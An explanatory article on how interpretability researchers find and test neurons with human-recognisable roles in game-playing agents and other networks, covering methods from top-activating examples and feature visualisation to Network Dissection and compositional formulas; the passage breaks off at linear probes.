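# Interpretable neurons in neural network agents: how units with human-recognisable roles are found and tested

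## Units, concepts and game-playing agents

An artificial neural network is a program that turns numbers into other numbers through many small calculations, whose settings come from automatic training rather than from a programmer. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those calculations do. Some look for single components with a role that a person could recognise and name, such as one that becomes active when a coin appears in a video game, or one that becomes active when both legs of a landing craft touch the ground.

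Where units with human-recognisable roles exist, they are by-products of training rather than designed by hand. Researchers therefore have to search for them and then test whether each unit's apparent role is real or a coincidence.

### Neurons, channels and activations

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the total through a non-linear function. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

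A hypothetical neuron in a network that lands a spacecraft is active only when both legs are on the ground. One input is 1 when the left leg touches the ground and 0 otherwise, and another does the same for the right leg. Both weights are 3 and the constant is −4. With both legs down, the total is 3 + 3 − 4 = 2, which ReLU leaves unchanged. With one leg down the total is −1, and with neither down it is −4. ReLU changes both of these to 0, so the neuron is inactive.

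The neuron's output is called its activation. Real networks contain neurons much like this one. *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a network for LunarLander, a standard practice task, in which neuron 19 has an activation of about 7.9 when both of the lander's legs touch the surface.

Networks that read images or boards usually have channels too. A channel applies the same small set of weights at every location, and its activation is a whole grid of numbers. Suppose a 3-by-3 board holds 1 where there is a piece and 0 where there is none. At each square, an invented channel adds that square's value to the value of the square diagonally below and to the right (anything off the board counts as 0), subtracts 1 and applies ReLU:

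```
board      activation
X . .      1 0 0
. X .      0 0 0
X . .      0 0 0
```

The single 1 marks the square where a diagonal pair begins. If the pair moves across the board, the 1 moves with it, so the grid shows whether the pattern is present and where.

Neurons and channels are both units, meaning components of a network whose activity a researcher can read separately. Some authors use the word more broadly. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) counts as a unit any function that turns the network's input into a single number, including weighted combinations of many neurons.

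### Agents

An agent is a network that chooses actions step by step in an environment, where each action affects its next input. The situation at one step is a state, and a complete run, such as one game or landing attempt, is an episode. The agent's policy is the set of probabilities it outputs for the available actions. LunarLander has four actions: fire the main engine, fire the left thruster, fire the right thruster, or do nothing. In some state the policy might be 0.7 for the main engine and 0.1 for each of the others.

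Many agents also output a value function, an estimate of how much reward is still to come. In symbols, the value of a state *s* is

V(*s*) = expected value of (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …),

where r₁ is the reward at the next step, r₂ the one after, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, ten extra steps of delay shrink a reward of 10 to about 9.

How people train an agent affects what its units could be for. In training by reward, the environment returns points, and a typical algorithm makes an action more likely when it led to more reward than the value function had predicted. In self-play, the agent's opponent is itself. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, learned this way: a search looked ahead from each position, and training pushed the network to match the moves the search favoured and to predict who would win. A network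 can also learn by predicting moves from records of games. OthelloGPT receives the moves so far in a game of Othello and outputs probabilities for the next one. Its best-known version learned from random legal games, so training gave it a reason to track which moves are legal and no reason to track which are good. (Strictly speaking it becomes an agent only when someone plays the moves it outputs.)

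### Three claims about a unit

A unit is human-recognisable if its activity follows a concept, meaning a property of a state that a person can define or recognise. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, tested whether people could recognise what units respond to, using 481 participants and two image-recognition networks. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit, nine contrasting images and two new ones, and had to pick the new image that belonged with the strongly activating group. If participants consistently choose correctly, the strongly activating images share a pattern that people can recognise in new images. If they do little better than guessing, they do not recognise what drives the unit. In a game, researchers can often do without participants because a few lines of code can check for a concept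 such as "both legs are down".

Recognising a pattern is only the start, though. Suppose a researcher finds a unit in a platform-game agent and gives it the label "coin". That could mean any of the following, and it is easy to slide from one to another:

- **Correlation.** The unit is more active in states with a coin than in states without one. A log of ordinary play is enough to establish this.
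- **Representation.** The activity carries information about the coin itself, and not about something that usually comes along with it. If every coin in the game sits next to a wall, a wall unit would produce the same log. To tell the two apart, someone has to build levels with a coin and no wall, or a wall and no coin.
- **Use.** The agent's choices depend on the unit in the way the label predicts. A unit could represent coins perfectly and still have no effect on any action. Evidence of use usually comes from an intervention, such as ablation (removing the unit's contribution and seeing how behaviour changes).

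A mislabelled unit can also have a large effect on behaviour. If the wall unit in that game is switched off, the agent may well stop reaching coins. To anyone who hadn't tried the rearranged levels, this would seem to confirm the label "coin".

Careful papers specify whether they are claiming that a unit responds to a concept or that the agent uses it. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), searched AlphaZero's activations for human chess concepts and stated that their approach measures correlation "and not causation in any forms". Other descriptions combine the two claims. For example, the LunarLander work also describes a neuron in a card-playing agent that "detects" weak hands totalling 6 to 10, "driving the agent to Hit" (take another card). Detecting weak hands is a claim about what the neuron responds to, while driving the agent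 to hit is a claim about how the agent uses it, and each needs its own evidence.

### Why one unit might mean something, and why it might not

It isn't obvious that single neurons should represent concepts, because a concept could just as well correspond to a weighted mixture of a layer's activations.

The main reason to expect single neurons to have special standing is that ReLU acts on each neuron separately. Without ReLU, two neurons whose totals are *a* and *b* could be replaced with two that compute *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*. If the next layer undid the mixing, the network would compute exactly what it did before. With ReLU this no longer works. If *a* is 2 and *b* is −2, ReLU turns the originals into 2 and 0. The mixtures are 0 and 4, which ReLU leaves unchanged, so unmixing them gives 2 and −2 instead of 2 and 0.

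Putting unrelated concepts on one neuron can also lose information. If a coin adds 2 to a neuron's total and a wall subtracts 3, a coin beside a wall gives −1, which ReLU turns into 0, so the neuron's output no longer reflects the coin. This puts some pressure on training to keep unrelated concepts on separate neurons, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

Many neurons appear to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The best-known explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping combinations of neurons (a feature here is anything the network represents). For instance, four neurons A, B, C and D form six different pairs, so a network could assign each of six features its own pair. As long as only one feature is present at a time, the active pair identifies it. But each neuron belongs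 to three pairs, so it looks polysemantic when studied alone. The scheme also fails when several features are present at once. If the features assigned to AB and CD are both present, all four neurons are active, just as they would be for AC and BD. Superposition therefore suits features that are rarely present.

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, as the Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. For example, if two neurons store two features as their sum and their difference, each neuron responds to both features, even though there are as many neurons as features.

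Researchers now disagree about how common polysemantic units are. The dispute is mostly about language models, but the classic example comes from an image network, InceptionV1, where one neuron responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. In October 2026 Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for that network, and estimated from preliminary audits of one language model that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main role. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which relayed a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata's view is that the InceptionV1 neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. The same report quotes Chris Potts of Stanford University, who considers the essay little more than a hunch. Cammarata also calls the idea a working hypothesis and concedes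 that the percentage depends on the threshold for counting weak activations.

More systematic work followed within weeks. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata (2026), found that most neurons in one language model have either a single role or one that far outweighs the others, though some are "genuinely polysemantic". In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons add to a model's output and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

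Even when individual neurons are readable, there can be too many of them to read. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) counted how many neurons a language model must keep on each token (a word or piece of a word) for its prediction error to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the count rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. All of these findings come from language models, and Cammarata's also come from image networks. The neurons of a small agent trained by reward may be easier or harder to interpret, and the only way to find out is to examine them.

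### Two starting points

Chughtai, Batson and colleagues (2025) distinguish two approaches by what the researcher starts with. In model-first work, the researcher picks a component of the network, such as a unit, sees what activates it and writes a description of its role. Researchers doing human-first work instead choose a concept, such as "the king is in check", and search the network for activity that matches it.

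Model-first work can produce a plausible explanation that covers only a few examples. Most methods explain only a neuron's very highest activations, as *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) points out, and those may not be typical. Neuron 41 in the LunarLander network is active when the craft is high up or moving fast. A researcher who looked at ten top states, all from the start of a descent, would label it "altitude" and miss its response to speed. Even a fair description of what activates a unit can leave out what the unit does. Shone and Dunlap describe a language-model neuron that adds the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention "John".

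Human-first work can find only the concepts that researchers choose to look for. For example, a search of InceptionV1 with "cat" and "car" on its list of concepts but not "V shape" would match the famous neuron to cats, cars or both, and could not return Cammarata's answer. Such a search could miss more in games, since a strong agent may rely on distinctions that players have no word for. AI Impacts' *Do neural networks learn human concepts?* treats it as an open question how far networks learn concepts that people could understand.

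Long searches also turn up matches by chance. Checking 1,000 units against 100 concepts takes 100,000 comparisons, and if one unrelated pair in a thousand matches by chance, the search returns 100 false matches. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) compare the field to brain imaging in 2009, when researchers scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found "significant" brain activity because it did not correct for the number of comparisons. They note that several interpretability methods, including human-first probing, can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Running the same search on an untrained copy of the network is a useful check that takes little extra work.

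### Why games, and what sequences add

Games make this checking much easier. With photographs, someone has to decide whether a picture contains a "snout", and people disagree. In Othello, a short program can compute the exact board after any list of moves and check whether a move is legal, for as many positions as the researcher likes. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) takes advantage of this. A proposed label such as "active on this diagonal pattern" is precise enough for code to compare with the neuron's activation on every position. Games also let researchers build cases that ordinary play may never produce, such as the coin without the wall.

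But an agent acts over many steps, and that brings difficulties that a pile of unrelated photographs does not.

States within an episode resemble one another. At 60 frames a second, the twenty frames that activate a unit most strongly may all come from the same third of a second of play. Those frames may all show a coin, but they will also share the background, the score and the position of every enemy, and the unit could be responding to any of these. Ten thousand frames from five episodes are in some respects closer to five examples than to ten thousand. Samples should come from many episodes, and a label based on one set of episodes should be tested on another.

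An agent's own choices affect which states it encounters. If it always collects the key before it approaches the door, the logs will never show it near the door without the key, however long it plays. To separate the two concepts, the researcher has to start episodes from unusual positions or let a different player make some of the moves. The agent's influence on later states also complicates interventions. Changing a unit's activation at one step may change the action, which changes the next state. After fifty steps, the agent may be somewhere it never normally goes, for reasons that have little to do with the unit's label.

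A unit's activity may also match where the agent will be ten moves later, even if it matches nothing on the present screen. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) reports features of this kind in chess networks, linked to the agents' plans, although these were learned combinations of neurons rather than single neurons. To find such a unit, a researcher has to compare current activations with later moves. Even a good match is ambiguous, because a unit that predicts the agent will go left could be part of a plan or could just respond to a wall on the right, which would make any competent player go left.

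## Starting from the network: finding out what a unit responds to

The simplest way to find out what a unit responds to is to run the network on many inputs and look at the ones that activate the unit most. More complex methods generate new inputs, combine units or use a language model to do the interpretation, but several of them still rely on those top inputs and so share the weaknesses of the simplest method.

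### Top-activating examples

The researcher records the unit's activation on a large set of inputs, inspects the ten or twenty inputs with the highest activations, and labels the unit with whatever they have in common. A channel outputs a grid of values, so the researcher ranks inputs by a single number, such as the largest value in the grid.

Suppose an invented unit in a platform-game agent has these activations on ten frames, each from a different episode:

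| Frame | What is on screen | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | coin on a ledge | 9 |
| 2 | coin by a wall | 8 |
| 3 | coin in the open | 8 |
| 4 | round saw on the floor | 6 |
| 5 | round saw on a ledge | 6 |
| 6 | round saw by a wall | 5 |
| 7 | round saw in the open | 5 |
| 8 | crate | 0 |
| 9 | ladder | 0 |
| 10 | empty corridor | 0 |

The unit is active on more frames with saws, which the agent should avoid, than with coins, but anyone who inspects only the top three frames will label it "coin". The unit might respond to round things in general or to two unrelated things, and the top three frames can't show which. A bigger dataset makes this worse, because if it contains a thousand coin frames, a researcher could look through the top thousand examples without seeing a saw.

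*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) provides the best-known evidence that this happens in real networks. The researchers ran BERT, an early language model, on about 625,000 sentences from four collections. Among questions from the website Quora, those that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with a date, and in a set of novels they described people taking objects out of coats and briefcases. Each collection on its own gave a clear and convincing label for the neuron, but no two labels agreed.

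Other neurons, like neuron 221, showed different patterns in different collections, with an average of 2.5 patterns per neuron across the four. Two annotators looked at top-ten lists mixed with random sets of sentences, without knowing which were which. Both found a pattern in the lists of 20 out of 25 neurons, but in only 4 out of 29 random sets. They also found patterns for 27 of 33 random directions, which are arbitrary weighted mixtures of all the neurons. A clear pattern in a top-ten list is therefore poor evidence that a unit has a special role. However, the "neurons" in this study were the 768 numbers in BERT's final summary of a sentence. No ReLU-like function acts on those numbers one by one, so there was less reason to expect individual numbers to be meaningful.

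Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the datasets. Each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's internal space, and sentences close together there tend to be similar, so the most extreme sentences in any region will look alike. The activation ranges of the top ten sentences from two datasets overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other cases, all ten sentences from one dataset activated the neuron more than any of the ten from the other. A researcher with only the weaker dataset would have mistaken the neuron's moderate range for its peak.

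The obvious remedy is to use more varied examples. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) took each neuron's top examples from at least two of the many smaller datasets that made up its corpus. It also concentrated on neurons that predict one particular next word, which are more likely to behave the same way everywhere. These choices make the results depend less on a single dataset, but they don't address moderate activations, which the paper left for later work. Other researchers include inputs that activate the neuron less strongly. One baseline in *Circuit Insights* (2025) draws 15 inputs at random from the top 1,000, and a method for image networks divides a neuron's activation range into five bands and describes each separately. For a game agent, varied examples would be frames from many episodes and, ideally, from more than one player.

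### Feature visualisation

Instead of searching a dataset, a researcher can construct an input that activates the unit as much as possible. The procedure starts from random noise and repeatedly nudges every number in the input in the direction that raises the activation. Written as an objective, it looks for

x\* = argmax over x of [ a(x) − λR(x) ],

where a(x) is the unit's activation on input x, R(x) is a penalty for inputs that look unnatural, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. Each step is

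x ← x + η ∇ₓ[ a(x) − λR(x) ],

where ∇ₓ is the gradient (how fast the bracket changes as each input number changes) and η is a small step size. For an image network the result is a picture, often a strange one, full of repeated eyes or fur or wheels.

The landing-craft neuron from earlier shows why the penalty is needed. Its total was 3 × (left leg) + 3 × (right leg) − 4. With both legs down, both inputs are 1 and the activation is 2. One step with η at 0.1 raises each input to 1.3 and the activation to 3.8. Without a penalty, the inputs keep growing and soon reach 5, with an activation of 26, even though an input of 1 already means the leg is on the ground. The researcher can easily fix this by forbidding inputs above 1. It's much harder to write a penalty that keeps a chess position legal or a game frame playable, and feature visualisation failed when other researchers tried it on an agent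 for the platform game CoinRun.

Researchers have doubts about the method even for ordinary photographs. People find these pictures harder to interpret than real top-activating images, so *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) used real images instead. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations show almost anything while its behaviour on real images hardly changes.

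Most networks have not been tampered with, so the researchers' more important test used an ordinary one, InceptionV1. They visualised units in the last layer, where each unit stands for one class of image, so its role is known. If a visualisation of "cat" shows what the network uses to recognise cats, feeding it back in should activate roughly the same earlier units as a photograph of a cat. The researchers measured this similarity on a scale where 1 is the typical match between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the typical match between photographs of different classes, such as a cat and a pizza. The visualisations scored close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the network, and their scores rose only in the last third.

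Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what even perfect visualisations of a unit's extremes can reveal about its other responses. Suppose a visualisation supplies the input where a unit reaches its maximum of 10 and the input where it reaches its minimum of 0. Guessing 5 for any new input can't be wrong by more than 5, and no other rule can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general. For any rule, there is some unit with the same two extreme inputs on which the rule is off by at least 5 somewhere. Nor can a person be guaranteed to predict correctly whether a new input's activation is nearer the top or the bottom of the range, unless they already know something strong about the unit, such as that its activation changes very slowly as the input changes.

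That statement is about worst cases, so it leaves open whether trained networks have many units that agree at their extremes and differ everywhere else. The researchers still consider the pictures useful for generating ideas. They advise using visualisation to explore rather than to confirm, and always alongside real examples. The same argument about maxima applies to top-activating examples, which maximise activation over a dataset instead of over all possible inputs.

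### Factorising a layer

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) starts from a whole layer and looks for groups of units that tend to be active together. The input is a table A with one row for each location in each image or board, and one column for each channel. The method approximates this table as the product of two smaller ones:

A ≈ WH, choosing W ≥ 0 and H ≥ 0 to minimise ‖A − WH‖²,

where the double bars mean adding up the squared differences between corresponding entries. If A has n rows and c columns, then W is n by k and H is k by c, where k is the number of factors and the researcher picks it in advance. Each row of H is a recipe, listing how much of each channel goes into one factor. Each row of W lists how strongly the factors are present at one location. Nothing may be negative, so factors can only add up and never cancel out, and this suits layers that end in ReLU.

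In a small invented case, three channels have these activations at four locations:

```
     A              W           H
  2  1  0         1  0       2  1  0
  4  2  0    =    2  0       0  1  3
  0  1  3         0  1
  2  2  3         1  1
```

At the last location both factors are present, and (2, 1, 0) plus (0, 1, 3) gives (2, 2, 3). A researcher can now colour each board square or patch of screen by its values in W, and might find that factor one marks coins and factor two marks saws. That would be a discovery about the layer rather than about any one channel, because the coin factor is two parts channel 1 to one part channel 2, and channel 2 also contributes to the saw factor. Ablating channel 2 as "the coin channel" would therefore disturb both factors.

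A factor coincides with a single unit only when its row of H has one non-zero entry, and the objective does not require this. The results also depend heavily on k, the number of factors. Too few factors lump unrelated things together, and too many split one thing into fragments. Different random starting points can lead to different results. The method is attractive because it may reduce a layer with hundreds of channels to a dozen maps, which a person can look through in an afternoon. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues used it to look for patterns in AlphaZero that they had not anticipated.

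To test whether such combinations are easier to interpret than single units, Klindt and colleagues compared neurons in an early layer of an image network with directions found by several methods, including NMF. They rated each neuron or direction by how similar the five images that activated it most were to one another. Directions from K-means, a clustering method, scored higher than both single neurons and NMF directions. Like any top-five list, however, this rating ignores weaker activations, so a direction can score well even if the images that activate it less strongly have little in common.

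### Descriptions written by language models

Reading examples takes a person several minutes per unit, and even modest language models have hundreds of thousands of neurons. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, handed the job to GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. The neurons belonged to GPT-2 XL, a much smaller and older model. Their procedure became the template for most later work:

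1. An explainer (a language model) receives text excerpts that strongly activate the neuron, with each token's activation rescaled to run from 0 to 10. It writes a short description, such as "references to the 1980s".
2. A simulator (also a language model) receives the description and some text, but not the activations. It predicts a number from 0 to 10 for every token. If it puts half its probability on 10 and half on 6, the prediction is 8.
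3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

With p for the predictions and a for the activations, the correlation is

r = average of [(a − mean of a) × (p − mean of p)] / (spread of a × spread of p),

where "spread" means the standard deviation. It equals 1 when the two rise and fall in perfect proportion and 0 when there is no linear relationship. In the coin-and-saw example, predicting 10 for every frame with a coin and 0 for the rest gives r = 0.72 over the ten frames. The label "coin or saw" gives 0.93.

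According to OpenAI's own summary of the work, the vast majority of these early descriptions scored poorly, and just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had descriptions that scored 0.8 or more. GPT-4's descriptions were also worse than ones written by people. The scores rose when GPT-4 was asked to think of counterexamples and then revise each description based on how the neuron responded to them.

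A year later Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), at the research organisation Transluce, described all 458,752 neurons in the feed-forward (MLP) layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. Their main improvement, reported in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, was to generate many descriptions of each neuron and keep the best. For each neuron, an explainer read 10 to 20 top excerpts and wrote 25 candidates, and a simulator trained for the purpose scored them on fresh text. Candidates for the same neuron can get very different scores. For one neuron, "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while a list of word fragments containing "ab", such as "stab" and "LAB", scored 0.86. Neurons in this model can have negative as well as positive activations, so the team described both. The work cost about $0.046 per neuron.

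On 100 randomly chosen neurons, the automated descriptions averaged 0.61 and those of a human expert 0.55. The expert was one of the researchers, saw the same excerpts, spent about 3.6 minutes on each neuron and could revise a description to raise its score. Because the simulator had been trained on descriptions much like the automated ones, its scores might have been biased towards them, so the team repeated the comparison with an ordinary language model as simulator. The averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34, but the order stayed the same. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the 0.61 score, which depends heavily on the simulator. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, raise the related concern that, when the simulator is an opaque model, a high score may reflect its ability to spot patterns more than the quality of the description.

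The choice of test text matters at least as much. Choi and colleagues scored each description on the 20 excerpts with the highest activations plus 5 random ones, and they acknowledge that this mostly measures the top of the range. If the invented unit is scored similarly, on the three coin frames plus the crate and the ladder, "coin" gets a near-perfect 0.996, and so does "coin or saw", because the test contains no saw. A human expert working from top excerpts would have the same problem, so beating one shows little about the rest of the neuron's range.

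In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) explain that checking a label against top examples measures only recall, the share of a unit's activating inputs that fit the label. A label as vague as "something on screen" has perfect recall. They instead estimated the correlation between label and activation over all inputs, with paid raters judging whether each image contained the concept, and compared methods for two image networks. The method from *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, which describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, performed best, ahead of newer methods that use language models to write prose descriptions. The invented unit suggests one possible reason, since "3 × coin + 2 × saw" correlates with its activations at 0.99 and no yes-or-no label does as well. A later version of the study, *Beyond Top Activations*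 (2026), notes that the comparison covers only a few models and layers, so the ranking may not carry over to other kinds of neuron.

Cost is no longer the main obstacle to describing features automatically. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open tools, estimated that describing 1.5 million learned features of GPT-2 with its pipeline would cost $1,300 using an open model, against about $200,000 with earlier methods. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, which presents the pipeline, also introduces five new ways to score the descriptions. In one of them, the judge decides only whether a text would activate the feature, which is easier than predicting a number for every token.

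### What a unit does to the output

All of these descriptions concern only the inputs that activate a unit. OpenAI's summary gives the example of a neuron active on full stops. The neuron might help the network capitalise the next word or keep count of sentences, and a list of the texts that activate it could not show which.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, started from the other end. Each neuron in a language model adds a fixed vector v, scaled by its activation, to the model's running representation of the text. Their VocabProj method computes

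w = W_U · LayerNorm(v),

where LayerNorm rescales the vector and W_U is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its final representation into a score for every token. The highest entries in w are the tokens that the neuron promotes, and an explainer turns them into a description. The calculation needs no input text at all. A second method, TokenChange, holds the neuron at a high activation while the model reads 32 random snippets and records which tokens' scores change most, so it is a real intervention where VocabProj only reads the weights.

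They tested descriptions in two ways. In the input test, a language model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the neuron and five that should not, and the description passed if the first group had the higher average activation. This test is easy to pass, since any difference in the right direction counts. In the output test, they amplified the neuron while the model wrote text, and a judge given only the description had to tell that text apart from two decoys. On 2,560 neurons from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, descriptions from top examples passed the input test 86% of the time, against 71% for VocabProj and 74% for TokenChange. The order reversed on the output test, and descriptions that combined both kinds of evidence generally did best across the two tests.

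Combining descriptions of a feature's inputs and outputs can reveal something that neither would alone. One feature in the study was active on sentences about business and competition and promoted the concept of war. These make sense together, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". Output descriptions also helped with features that seemed never to activate. The researchers took 1,850 such features from another model, where each feature was a learned combination of neurons, and built prompts from the tokens each one promoted or suppressed. The prompts activated 62% of the features from one part of the network and 9% from another. Those features had seemed inactive only because the dataset lacked text that activated them.

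The same calculation is possible for a game agent but less informative. A language model has a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, so a list of the ones a neuron promotes can almost define its role. LunarLander has only four actions, so we learn very little about a neuron's role from knowing that it promotes "fire the left thruster".

### Agents that run their own experiments

A researcher who suspected that the coin unit responded to round things would make frames with saws or wheels and check whether the unit responded. Several recent systems automate that step. MAIA (2024), built for image networks, gives a language model tools to inspect top-activating images, generate new ones and edit existing ones before it describes the unit. This takes much more computation than a single pass over top examples. *AnyBottle* (2026) calls it impractical for thousands of features, but practical once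 another method has narrowed them to a handful.

The 2026 systems mostly study language models. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 examines the latest results, writes three to five hypotheses that could explain them, and chooses the next experiments, repeating these steps until it settles on an answer. HYVE, the agent in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), must also write a plan before testing a hypothesis, specifying which result would support it and which would refute it. This is a sensible precaution, because a fluent model can come up with an explanation for almost any result. HYVE then writes and runs the code for the test, which may ablate a component or swap its activations between inputs. If the hypothesis is refuted, it is added to HYVE's instructions, and HYVE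 tries again.

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) applied a similar loop directly to neurons. Its agent writes pairs of closely matched prompts, one that should activate the neuron and one that should not, and revises its description of the neuron when the prediction fails. After a few rounds, its descriptions were better than one-shot ones. Predictions averaged over 75% accuracy across the neurons, and the system rediscovered some neurons that people had identified by hand. However, the model was a favourable case because its designers had trained it to have few connections between neurons, partly to make it easier to interpret.

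Game agents would suit this kind of system well. An automated experimenter could place a saw where a coin had been, run the agent for one step and read the activation. In games, code that checks for the concept can often supply the predictions instead of the simulator, and a low score can then only mean that the label is wrong or incomplete. Much of the labelling in games is still manual, including that of the channels in a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

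## Starting from a human concept: searching for units that match it

A search that starts from human concepts begins with a list of them and a way to tell which inputs contain each one. The researcher then scores every unit against every concept and looks for strong matches. Most such work on single units, including the main study of game-playing agents, follows a method built for photographs.

### Network Dissection

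Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, wanted to label the channels of image-recognition networks without relying on anyone's impression of the top images. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Collect labelled concepts. The researchers merged several datasets into one, called Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts such as lamps, wheels, wood and the colour blue. For most of them, Broden marks exactly which pixels show the concept.
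2. Run the network on every image, record each channel's grid of activations and stretch the grid to the size of the image.
3. Give each channel its own threshold, set so that its activation exceeds the threshold at 0.5% of all locations. The channel counts as active there and inactive everywhere else.
4. Compare the active pixels with the pixels that show each concept.
5. Label the channel with the best-matching concept, as long as the match scores above 0.04.

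The score is the Jaccard similarity, also called intersection over union:

J = |A ∩ C| / |A ∪ C|,

where A is the set of places where the unit is active, C is the set of places where the concept is present, and the bars count the members of a set. J is 1 when the two sets are identical and 0 when they never overlap.

In the invented coin-and-saw example, the threshold determines which concept matches the unit better. The unit's activations were high on three frames with coins, lower on four frames with saws, and zero on three other frames. If any activation above 0 counts as active, A contains seven frames, so "coin" scores 3/7 (0.43) and "saw" scores 4/7 (0.57). If only activations above 7 count, A contains just the three coin frames, so "coin" scores 1 and "saw" scores 0.

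The cut-off of 0.04 is lenient. If a channel is active on 0.5% of all pixels and lamps also fill 0.5%, J reaches 0.04 when only 8% of the channel's active area lies on lamps. That is still about 16 times the overlap expected by chance, so the match is real, but calling the channel a "lamp detector" overstates it. Bau and colleagues found that other cut-offs changed how many channels earned a label but not how networks ranked.

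They also asked people whether each label described most of a channel's top image patches. Among channels in the last convolutional layer that people had been able to label, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human ones. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. The automatic labels did worse there partly because Broden has few words for the simple shapes and textures that early channels respond to.

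A key experiment in the paper tested whether single channels match human concepts better than random mixtures of channels do. Earlier work had found that random mixtures of units looked just as meaningful as the units themselves. If so, we would learn little about a channel by labelling it "lamp". Bau and colleagues used a rotation, which loses no information, to replace the 256 channels of one layer with 256 random mixtures. When they repeated the search on the mixtures, the number of different concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. The drop was smaller when they rotated the channels less.

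So the original channels line up with human concepts far more often than arbitrary directions do, as expected from the argument about ReLU. A longer follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reached the same conclusion. But the drop was 80%, and some random mixtures still received labels, so a score above the cut-off doesn't prove that a particular unit has a special role.

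### Combining concepts with AND, OR and NOT

No single concept fits the coin-and-saw unit, but "coin OR saw" scores 1. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) extended Network Dissection to formulas like this one. There are too many formulas to try them all, so they used beam search. The program scores each concept on its own and keeps the best ten. It then combines each of these with every other concept, using AND, OR and AND NOT, again keeps the best ten, and repeats this step until the formulas reach a maximum length.

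They applied the method to the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of a scene-recognition network. The average score rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Network Dissection had labelled unit 106 "bullring", with a score of 0.05. A longer formula scored 0.17 and listed pitches, volleyball courts, baseball fields and tennis courts, while excluding football fields. The unit apparently responds to sports grounds in general, and "bullring" was the closest single word.

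Mu and Andreas then read the formulas of 128 units and judged that 69% described a meaningful combination, while 31% included unrelated concepts. They sometimes inferred a concept that the formula didn't name. For example, the objects in "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" all have vertical rails. Broden has no label for vertical rails, so the search could only list things that have them. Similarly, "coin OR saw" might be the closest the search could get to "round" without a label for it.

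A search that allows formulas of up to ten concepts can't score lower than one limited to single concepts, because it can still return the best single concept. Some of the extra terms may only fit accidents of the sample. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, warn that adding terms can raise the score artificially.

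Beam search can also miss the best formula. Suppose a neuron is active when a craft is both near the ground and falling fast. Each concept alone is a poor match, because a craft near the ground is usually slow and a fast one is usually high up. If ten other concepts score better on their own, the search discards both before trying them together. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, measured how often this happens. Their algorithm calculates the best score that any extension of a partial formula could reach and drops the partial formula only if that score is too low for any extension to be the best, so it always finds the best formula of the allowed length and form. When concepts overlapped, 10–40% of the formulas from beam search were not the best available. The tests covered only image networks, but concepts in games overlap too, since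 a craft can be high, fast and tilted at once.

### Linear probes

A linear probe looks for a concept in a whole layer at once. The researcher takes many inputs with known answers, such as frames with and without a coin, and trains a simple model to predict the answer from the layer's activations:

p = σ(b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ),

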